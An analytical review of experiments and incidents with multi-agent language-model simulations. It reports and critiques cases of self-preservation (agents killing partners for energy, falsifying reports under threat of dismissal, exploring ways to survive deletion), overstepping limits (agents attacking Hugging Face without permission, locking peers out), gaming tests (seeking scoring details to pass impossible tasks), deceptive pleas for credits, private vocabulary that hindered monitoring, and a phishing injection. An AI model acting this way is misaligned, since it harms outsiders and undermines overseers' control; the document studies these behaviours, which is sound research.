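The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* have no stated goal. They move around a grid looking for energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, and standing still uses 1. An agent can share energy with others nearby, kill another agent and take its energy, or reproduce if it has saved 150 units. The prompt includes a warning that an agent that runs out of energy will die.

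When energy was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without being told to. The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Neither could last more than about 20 turns without taking energy from the other.

In a separate experiment, an agent had to collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version the path was safe. In the other, a poison zone blocked the way, and the prompt included a warning that stepping into it would soon be fatal. The table combines the results.

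| Model | Attacked partner | Attacked, with prompt calling it a game | Shared energy | Followed task, safe path | Followed task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
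| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Every percentage in the table is a rounded multiple of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the prompt described the simulation as a game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The table shows that these models can behave very differently, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often any of them attacks.

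A general drive to survive should make an agent more willing to attack and less willing to enter the poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but the other models mostly don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its partner in half the trials, yet always entered the poison when the task required it. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but gave its energy away in most of the two-agent trials.

Refusing to enter may also have been sensible for an agent that cared only about the task. Agents that went ahead advanced only 6 or 7 cells on average, compared with about 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected this would have nothing to gain from entering. To separate concern for survival from doubts about success, a test would need poison that kills the agent only after it has delivered the treasure.

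### Why the results differ

Switching from the individual goal to the group goal in the Energy Society showed that the agents' instructions explain part of the contrast. Neither of the other simulations included such a comparison. Mohammadi and Yavari told every agent that survival was its primary goal and urged agents to act decisively instead of talking for too long. Both instructions may have encouraged agents to use the grid, but every version of the experiment included them.

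The choice of model matters at least as much. Within both DECIDE-SIM and the Sugarscape experiments, every model faced the same rules, yet some caused no harm and others caused a great deal. Two models appear in both, and neither ever attacked its partner. Claude 3.5 Haiku also almost never used the grid, but GPT-4o-mini's groups used it about eight times per run, so an agent that spares its partners may still harm outsiders. The Energy Society tested only small models, none of which appear in the other two simulations, so its agents' generosity can't be compared directly with the behaviour of GPT-4o or Gemini. None of the three simulations tested the strongest models of late 2026.

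The risk of helping also varied. Under ordinary conditions, a small model in the Energy Society usually earned enough to donate, and if it ran out, another agent could revive it. Two starving agents on the Sugarscape grid had nothing to spare, so any gift brought the giver closer to a permanent death.

Helping was even less practical in DECIDE-SIM. Under scarcity, the four agents and the battery held 50 units in total, exactly what the group needed. An agent had a surplus to give only if it had taken more than its share of the battery or used the grid. When power was abundant, no agent needed a gift. An agent also had to meet the recipient at the discussion table to transfer power, which could use up turns. The useful way to cooperate was to divide the battery equally, so counting transfers misses most of the cooperation that mattered. Mohammadi and Yavari nevertheless take the near absence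 of transfers as a sign of a fundamental limit in the models' willingness to help.

The three designs also differ in how long the danger lasts. Two agents with 20 units each face one short emergency, and DECIDE-SIM's agents know they need to last only 13 turns. The Energy Society's 30 days leave more time for repeated rescues to wear a donor down, but that is still short compared with simulations such as Emergence World.

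### Cooperation that appears under danger or competition

Agents sometimes cooperate even when they are in danger. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 GPT-4 agents escaping from a room after an earthquake. The room had three exits, and the prompt warned that anyone still inside after 50 rounds would die. Agents that could talk told those nearby which exits looked less crowded and encouraged one another, although nobody had instructed them to cooperate. They also spread more evenly across the exits than agents that couldn't talk.

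Communication had a small effect on survival. After 30 rounds, an average of 92 agents had escaped with communication and 88 without it. By the end, almost everyone had escaped in both cases. Wu and colleagues didn't include a version without danger, so the experiment can't show that the earthquake made agents more cooperative. Helping was also easy, because an agent could warn others about a crowded exit without giving up its own chance to escape.

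The researchers also found that competition needn't prevent cooperation, though in this case the cooperation was collusion. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. When they couldn't talk, their prices settled at around 7, above the competitive level of 6. When they could talk, prices approached 8, the level that maximised their joint profit.

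In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a group of nine agents that became more peaceful after a violent start. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, had its own levels of aggression, greed and strength, and remembered its last 30 interactions. The agents could farm, trade or rob. At first they robbed each other, but over time they gave up some of their freedom to a single powerful agent in return for protection, and peaceful trade replaced robbery.

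Dai and colleagues compare this to Thomas Hobbes's theory that people accept a ruler to escape constant conflict. The result suggests that repeated danger can push self-interested agents towards an arrangement that a short test would miss. However, the prompt already described the agents as wanting peace and stability for their long-term survival. The simulation shows how agents can act on that desire, but it is weaker evidence that danger alone would make them want peace. A peace that depends on one ruler may also break down if that ruler is eliminated.

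### The dispute over a survival instinct

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* concludes that they do. It argues that people write constantly about staying alive, so models trained on human writing absorb the same priorities. The prompts set no survival goal, and similar behaviour appeared when the researchers replaced the word "kill" with "eliminate" or left it out.

Models can also protect themselves when they have no other agent to compete with. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the job of reporting a company's profits and warned it that repeated losses would lead to its dismissal. Four models each did the task five times. All reported accurately in the two profitable years. Falsification then became more common as the threat continued, rising from 7 of 20 reports in the first year of losses to 10 in the second and 14 in the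 third. The experiment had no version with losses but no threat, so some models may have falsified reports to please the company or complete the job well.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the same fact about human writing but reaches the opposite conclusion. Longer prompts with more context increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them. The paper interprets such talk as an imitation of how people write about survival, not the expression of a self. On this view, a model that reads about energy, death and killing continues the story as a human author might.

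The Sugarscape prompts include much that could lead a model to write such a story: a statement that the agent can die, a list of its descendants and a request every turn for its thoughts and feelings. GPT-4o attacked much less often when the prompt added that the agent was a player in a game. The researchers suggest that its earlier attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine instinct. But the added sentence didn't change what the agent stood to lose, since it would still disappear if it ran out of energy. The drop fits role-play at least as well, because a player in a game is a different character from a creature fighting for its life.

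Lu and colleagues found similar sensitivity to wording. They gave models a choice between a safe action that might lead to their shutdown and a harmful one that would protect them. Qwen3-8B chose the harmful action in 8% of cases, and in 46% after the researchers added a few sentences saying that its mission mattered most and that shutdown would turn it into a useless entity. The researchers also identified a pattern of activity inside the models that was associated with self-preservation. Strengthening it made harmful choices more common and weakening it made them rarer, so the behaviour doesn't depend only on the prompt's wording. Lu and colleagues don't claim that this proves the models have a personality, and playing a role would presumably also affect a model's internal activity.

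A third explanation doesn't depend on an instinct or a role. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a capable system may protect itself as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, because it can't achieve that goal if it stops running. This fits the Energy Society well, because agents there kept their energy when told to accumulate it and gave it away when told to serve the group. It is harder to apply to DECIDE-SIM, where some agents collected many times more power than they could use in 13 turns.

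*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more controlled test. A model compares two AI systems and recommends which one a company should use. In one version it plays the system already in place, and in the other it plays the proposed replacement. The performance figures are the same in both versions, so an impartial model should make the same recommendation each time. The test measures how often a model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but recommends replacing it when it plays the replacement. Models reversed their recommendation most often when the two systems performed almost equally well. When playing the current system, they also invented problems with switching, such as integration costs, which they dismissed when playing the replacement.

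The reversal rules out the possibility that the model only prefers established systems or is cautious about change. But a model could still favour whichever side it represents because it has been assigned that side, as a lawyer does, without any concern for its own survival. A useful extension would have the model represent one of two human candidates for a job. If the bias were just as strong, self-preservation would be a poor explanation for it.

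Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that a single instinct overrides a model's other tendencies. Such an instinct should persist when the wording changes and should affect related choices in similar ways, but most of these models fail at least one of those tests. If the models are role-playing, the results are harder to generalise, because a model may behave well in a simulation that resembles a game and badly in one that resembles a disaster. Role-play could still cause harm, since an agent with access to a real power supply could cut off a hospital whether it was trying to survive or playing a character that was.

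## Running agent societies for days or weeks

The agents in the Energy Society made one main choice a day for 30 days, and most of the other simulations ended after a dozen or so rounds. An agent that runs continuously for two weeks can take thousands of actions, and the early ones affect the later ones. If it keeps records, it can hold a past wrong against another agent for days. A group can pass rules that still apply long after the vote. Errors can also last, because an agent may save a false belief to memory, later read it as fact and pass it on.

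Long memory can help cooperation, because retaliation only deters defection if agents remember who defected, and lasting rules can settle disputes before they grow. But a group's behavior in its first few hours may not predict its behavior in the second week.

### Ten agents in a town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns that ran for 15 days. Two well-known earlier simulations were shorter. Smallville, Stanford's town of agents, covered at most seven simulated days, and Project Sid, which put agents in the game Minecraft, ran for four hours.

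Each town has more than 40 locations and ten agents with set roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. The agents can browse the internet and use more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as moving, talking, publishing and paying. Each agent has a dated log of events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and a record of its relationship with each other agent, including past conflicts and how much it trusts that agent.

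An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent "dies" when its energy reaches zero. Recharging requires credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its recent work at a regular meeting, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for gifts or steal up to ten credits at a time. Because credits can come from votes and gifts, an agent's survival depends partly on what its neighbours think of it.

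The agents can also vote to change the rules, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one. A proposal passes if at least 70% of agents support it, which in a full town means the proposer and six others. The threshold becomes harder to meet as a group shrinks. If only living agents count, three survivors must all agree to pass anything, because two out of three is 67%.

The researchers compared five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

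### How the five worlds ended

The table shows how many agents survived and how many crimes they committed, meaning successful assaults, thefts and arsons.

| World | Survivors after 15 days | Recorded crimes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | No crimes at any point |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Crimes rose steeply until about day 11, then levelled off |
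| Grok | 0 | 183 | All agents dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents dead within seven days |

Most of the crime totals come from *Emergence World*, by Emergence AI, the company behind the study. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, and press reports such as heise's *Research simulation* repeated the figure as over 350. The agent-by-agent counts in the paper by Akkil and colleagues add up to 237, and neither source explains the difference. The paper also lists 28 arsons for an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* correctly gives 683 as the total for the ten Gemini agents but later attributes all 683 crimes to one.

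Only the Claude world both kept its members and stayed peaceful. Its agents passed twelve measures within the first simulated day, including a tax on inactivity and a system of reputation scores. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. This could mean that the agents agreed with each other, or that they approved almost any proposal.

There was also some dishonesty in the peaceful Claude world. Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the record of credits and found 18 cases there of an agent begging for credits and claiming to have none when it still had some. That was more than in any other world, though one lie sent to five neighbours counts as five cases. False pleas exploit agents' willingness to rescue others, and if they become common, generous agents have reason to ignore real emergencies.

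An AI classifier that checked every logged action flagged nothing in the Claude world until the tenth day, so a week-long test would probably have missed the deception.

The Grok world ended in violent collapse. Two agents exchanged punches within hours of the start. Thefts and threats followed, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, divides the 183 crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons.

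It is less clear that violence caused the deaths. A punch can't kill in this simulation, since agents die only if they run out of energy or the group votes to remove them. Theft could have left victims unable to recharge. But one Grok agent had about 15 credits when it told others it was dying, and it never recharged. The classifier's daily record shows that activity in the Grok world lasted into the sixth calendar day, slightly later than the reported four days, and that activity in the GPT-5-mini world lasted only one day longer. Both groups may have died mainly because they neglected their energy.

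The agents in the GPT-5-mini world died out peacefully. They wrote proposals, but nobody voted on them, and according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. By crime count alone, this world would rank just behind Claude's.

All ten agents in the Gemini world survived the full 15 days, but Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons there. A tester who counted only survivors would be misled. The agents also developed elaborate shared stories with no basis in the town's records. Errors can grow in this way when agents mostly read and answer each other.

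Akkil and colleagues found that the worlds had clearly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early warnings could work for this reason. But two of the five worlds had died out by then, so a warning at the end of the week would have been too late for them. The mixed world is a better test. After seven days, the classifier had flagged about half as many actions there as in the Gemini world, but the mixed world later lost seven agents and the Gemini world lost none. Generosity would not have predicted these losses any better. Agents in the mixed world transferred an average of 4.4 credits a day to each other, compared with 1.4 in the Gemini world and 0.8 in the Claude world, although some of these transfers may have been payments rather than gifts.

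The survivors of the mixed world tried to rebuild by proposing a new member called Lux. The AI administrator that carries out successful proposals marked this one as complete, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a letter of welcome. They seem to have been willing to cooperate on recovery, but they relied on the administrator's false record.

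### What the prompts invited

The crime figures partly reflect how the researchers designed the town. They included tools for assault, theft and arson to create moral dilemmas. Agents also had to maintain their influence. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, just before a warning that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

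Some roles encouraged conflict too. The conflict mediator was instructed to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist was instructed to take what it could. In the Grok world, the intelligence specialist threw the first recorded punch, and the conflict mediator was its target.

Every world used the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none. But they make the crimes harder to interpret, because a model that attacks its neighbours in this town may be playing a violent character that the prompt suggested, as GPT-4o may have done on the Sugarscape grid. A useful comparison would keep the same tools but remove violence from the list of ways to gain influence.

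The choice of models also limits the comparison. Akkil and colleagues chose models partly for their low price, and they warn against ranking developers by the results. The models may have been unevenly matched. The Grok agents ran without a reasoning mode, and GPT-5-mini is a small version of OpenAI's main model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not Anthropic's smallest model.

The published figures describe one run of each world. The researchers ran each version several times and report that the overall pattern held, but they don't say how much the numbers of deaths and crimes varied between runs. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, told Live Science that the danger with such studies is reading too much into single runs. He argued that sudden changes in a group become scientific evidence only when researchers can reproduce and explain them.

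### Claude agents among other models

Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in its own world and in the mixed one. The table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The small rise for Claude, which attracted the most attention, came from one agent, Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoided. Flora, a Gemini agent, had been setting fire to buildings for days and had burned both Kade's home and the shared library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the second Claude agent committed none.

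Emergence AI argues that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation for Kade's actions, since Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, and only after repeated provocation. No agent in the Claude world committed arson, so we can't tell from that world how a Claude agent would have responded to it. Kade may have been equally willing to retaliate in both worlds.

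A researcher could separate the two explanations by placing a Claude agent among agents that attack each other but never attack it. If the Claude agent began stealing from bystanders, it would be adopting the group's norms. If it did not, retaliation would be the better explanation for Kade's behaviour.

The much larger change in the Grok agents also has more than one possible explanation. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding group restrained them. This is plausible, because the fights in the Grok world grew through retaliation, and a Grok agent in the mixed world had fewer neighbours likely to retaliate. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations.

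Averages for a model can hide even larger differences between its copies. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count. The third Gemini agent committed three, even though it was the conflict mediator. Neither the model nor the role explains this contrast well. In a long run, copies of one model accumulate different memories and relationships, so they may become less alike than copies in a short game.

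### The agent that voted for its own removal

Flora and Mira had chosen each other as romantic partners. Live Science reports that they became disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. Mira later regretted this, separated from Flora and campaigned for its own removal. According to Emergence AI, Mira then cast the deciding vote and described that vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove Flora.

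Emergence called this the first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to end itself. If Mira's vote was decisive, though, most of the group had also voted to remove Mira, because the proposal was already close to the 70% it needed.

Whether Mira was sacrificing itself is unclear. The group may have benefited from losing an agent with about a hundred violations, but Mira's diary entry mentions coherence, not the welfare of others. Mira may also have been playing a role, since romance, crime and remorse make a familiar plot. Rehm found that one sentence of framing could greatly change how often agents accepted removal, and Mira's memory of almost two weeks of dramatic events may have had a similar effect.

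Removals and deaths may also explain why crime levelled off in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the violence reached a natural limit or that the group developed restraint. But Emergence AI reports that crime levelled off around the time seven agents died. Two agents had committed most of the crimes, so losing them alone could have made the town peaceful, much as knocking out rivals preserved the apples in Perolat and colleagues' game.

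### Shocks in Emergence World 2

In September 2026, Emergence reported a second experiment with newer models and deliberate shocks. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes eight towns of ten agents each that researchers observed for 16 days. Seven towns each used one model, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and the eighth used a mixture. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, perhaps because he left out the mixed one.

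One shock was a phishing attack, in which agents received malicious instructions disguised as legitimate ones. According to 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, the instructions misled a group of ten agents, who leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. The episode ended with the burning of the town's central bank. Barkley describes another scenario in which agents accepted false information from their peers without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their members.

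The researchers also spread a false claim that human lawmakers were about to close the agents' world, according to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. Agents that believed humans might end the experiment explored ways to survive deletion. The threat applied to the whole town, so an agent that looked for an escape wasn't necessarily acting against its group. Whether it was cooperating would depend on whether it tried to save the others too and whether it accepted the operators' authority to stop the run.

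Akkil and colleagues had identified recovery as one of the main questions researchers could answer with such shocks. The press accounts of the second experiment describe the damage but don't report whether trust, sharing or order returned. Every town except Grok's lasted more than two weeks, but this doesn't show that they recovered, since the violent Gemini town in the first experiment also lasted that long.

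Measuring recovery would require data from before and after each shock, ideally alongside data from an identical town that had no shock. The second town is useful because agents can turn on each other without outside interference. Agents in the first mixed world voted to remove Mira although the researchers had staged no attack.

The new Grok town died out on the fourth day. *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that its agents exhausted their energy after failing to cooperate. The first experiment used an older version of Grok, so these models may have a lasting weakness in handling the town's economy. The result also supports the idea that the first Grok world ended more from lack of energy than from violence.

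A controlled test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) helps explain why false information can spread. One agent had to make decisions using reports from four sources, without being told that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing a route fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Newer models were generally better at noticing contradictions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be harder to mislead than the agents in the towns were.

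The agents in the second experiment also unexpectedly developed private expressions, which made the groups harder to monitor. According to La Nación, the researchers couldn't understand about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town. The figure stayed mostly below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns.

Some of this vocabulary seems to have helped agents cooperate. Agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to warn that misconduct would have consequences. In the mixed town, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute. A group can develop its own ways of holding members to account while becoming harder for people to oversee.

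### Emergence's case for verified limits

Emergence, which sells agent systems to businesses, uses these experiments to argue for safeguards outside the model. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no safeguards within a model could keep such systems predictable over time. He recommended a separate layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to guarantee what a system can and cannot do.

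There is a good argument for limits that don't depend on an agent's judgment. Akkil and colleagues' software already blocked agents from using certain tools in the wrong place, and the same method could have prevented every arson.

However, the experiments don't show that such limits are sufficient, or that safeguards within models must fail. In their own world, the Claude agents had access to all the criminal tools for 15 days and never used them. Their false pleas for credits were ordinary messages, which a block on arson or theft wouldn't have stopped. It also wouldn't have saved the GPT-5-mini agents, which died because they did too little.

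### Three copies with incompatible goals

In Emergence World, all ten agents could in principle do well. Anthropic tested what happens when only one agent can complete its task. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

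With every model, each of the three copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other's work. The conflict lasted until one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or time ran out. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

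The truces usually began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The agents then removed their harmful code, explained the problem and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

Mythos 5's success rate doesn't fully describe its behaviour. Copies of Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often locked the others out first, then restored their access and negotiated. A tester who recorded only the final outcome would miss the lockout. On a real system, an hour without access might do serious harm even if the agents later apologised.

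The agents in the peaceful Claude world also ran on Sonnet 4.6. They cooperated for 15 days with compatible goals, but copies of the same model often failed to settle a four-hour dispute when their goals clashed. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including the tools and instructions, so they don't isolate the effect of incompatible goals. Still, a long peaceful record is weak evidence about how a group will handle a conflict it has never faced.

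Even a truce may not give users what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their assigned tasks. In one case, an agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The agents settled their conflict peacefully, but the decision should perhaps have gone to the people who gave them conflicting instructions.

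Copies can also fail together when their goals don't conflict. In Anthropic's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents competing to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity adopted the same aggressive approach. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117.

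This tendency may help explain why, in the first Emergence World, every town that used a single model ended with either all ten agents alive or none, while the mixed town ended with three. If copies of a model make the same mistake about energy, they are likely to die at about the same time. But the agents also depended on one another for grants, so a few early deaths could have endangered the rest even if the agents had behaved differently from one another.

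## When agents gave up their own task for a group

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some risked or ended their own runs to gain information for the others. Nobody had designed the situation to study cooperation, and no rule rewarded an agent for helping, so the incident can show agents sacrificing themselves without a game's rules encouraging it. But without the controls of an experiment, the agents' motives are hard to establish.

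Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out an investigation at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was close to one model working with copies of itself.

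### How the group divided its work

Most of the agents that cooperated did so to pass their own tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks all wanted to find a way to pass without solving them, and they hoped that Hugging Face held useful information. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model classified 97 as wanting to know more about how the test was scored and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group.

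Sharing a discovery also required little sacrifice, because the agent could still use it, whereas an agent that leaves fish in a lake gives up part of its catch. This may be why the investigators noticed no free-riding, in which agents leave the common work to others. Agents preferred work that could help with their own task, but they rarely traded favours explicitly.

The agent that started the group passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more computation left. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the group's total while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

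Agents also developed rules for shared work, such as naming an owner for each item and letting others veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and took silence as consent. Other agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause or accidentally posted under another agent's name.

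### Agents that risked their own runs

Agents could get some information only by risking their own tasks. For example, an agent might disable a program that its own task needed, to see whether a replacement would appear. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail its task.

Agent 49903 proposed a way for agents to send back information about the scoring after submitting their answers. This could not benefit the sender, whose run would be over, and a mistake could ruin its score. The first volunteers, several agents near the end of their budgets, quickly tried it, and a few succeeded. One agent went ahead after reasoning that the information would help the shared pool but not itself.

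Recruitment became more organised when the coordinator began assigning agents with plenty of budget to find others with little left and persuade them to run risky tests. Recruiters also looked for agents that thought they had no score to lose because they had already seen the answer to their task by improper means and expected the scorer to disqualify them. These agents were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so they could still have passed.

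One recruit, KAM1196A, agreed to a test because it thought it should obey the collective, but later tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had no score to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided it should go ahead because that was fair and valuable to others. The investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

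A second recruit still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance. Other agents pressed it to go ahead, and it agreed after concluding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The outcome of that test is also unknown. The loss is clearer for an agent that volunteered for an attempt to restart its own environment, because its run ended right afterward. Other agents warned the group not to repeat the attempt.

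Agent 49903 abandoned a riskier version of its own idea. It estimated that the method had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of ruining its task. It thought the method would help only if an existing one failed, which it expected in less than 5% of cases. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting its answer.

Other agents objected to harming outsiders. OpenAI quotes agents that saw the attack, called it unethical and declined to join. Another agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued when a peer wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

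### How much the investigation can establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators could read only a small part of them themselves. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. The investigators caught several errors in this work and expected that others remained. They also found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, which could make a confused or pressured decision look more generous than it was.

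The investigators give no total for the agents that volunteered or refused. The best-documented cases are the ones the analysis agents picked out as interesting, so they show that self-sacrifice happened but not how often an agent would agree if asked. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its decision.

OpenAI removed some details from the published report, though the investigators say it generally withheld nothing important to their conclusions. A more serious obstacle to explaining the sacrifices is that the investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the model's training produced the behaviour.

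### Why agents might have volunteered

The simplest explanation is that these agents gave up little by volunteering, at least as they saw it. If so, volunteers should mostly be agents that were nearly out of budget or expected to fail, and agents with more to lose should refuse. The withdrawal of 49903 fits this prediction well. The volunteers' small budgets are weaker evidence, because recruiters looked for such agents. Having little to lose also can't explain why an agent would help, since a self-interested agent near its end has nothing to gain from a partner's future.

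Agents may have given up their own tasks because they deferred to their peers. If so, requests, deadlines and rank should matter more than the size of the benefit, as they apparently did for the agent that resumed its attack when it received a "GO". OpenAI has said that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. But deference doesn't easily explain the first volunteers, who acted on a suggestion before the coordinator had assigned any recruiters.

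Peers could also have influenced agents by example. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. He adds that agents were unlikely to find the group unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have welcomed an excuse for what they were inclined to do anyway. That would better explain why they joined the attack than why they gave up their own runs.

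Some outside commentators suspect that OpenAI trained groups of agents with shared rewards. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of them that succeed. One has a 20% chance of success but could give it up to raise the chances of the other four by 10 percentage points each. This sacrifice would remove 0.2 expected successes and add 0.4, so training would reinforce it. If each agent were rewarded only for its own success, training would discourage it. A model trained on shared rewards might still give up its own task in a test that scores each agent separately.

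If this explanation is right, agents should weigh the group's gain against their own loss, and give up even a good chance of success if enough others would benefit. KAM1196A's final reasoning looks like such a calculation. 49903's refusal is harder to explain this way. With hundreds of agents facing similar tasks, even a method that helped in fewer than 5% of cases might have been worth one agent's score. 49903 may have counted only its own benefit, or doubted that the test would teach the others much.

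OpenAI hasn't said whether it used shared rewards. Its technical report on the incident does say that it trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It used team rewards years earlier to train agents for the video game Dota 2, but that doesn't show how it trained this model. *Liquid Intelligence*, an online essay that finds the common explanations unconvincing, describes the agents as apparently serving a collective without being trained to. OpenAI's report contradicts part of that, though learning to collaborate on one task is still quite different from giving up a score for agents working on other tasks.

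The agents may instead have learned habits from working as subagents, which other agents launch to handle part of a task. A subagent usually reports to the agent in charge and submits no final answer, so it has no separate score to protect. An agent with these habits would be likely to accept assignments readily, hand over what it finds and treat its own run as expendable. Much of the group's work fits this description, especially the way agents passed assignments down. But KAM1196A agonised over giving up its run, which an agent with these habits would be unlikely to do.

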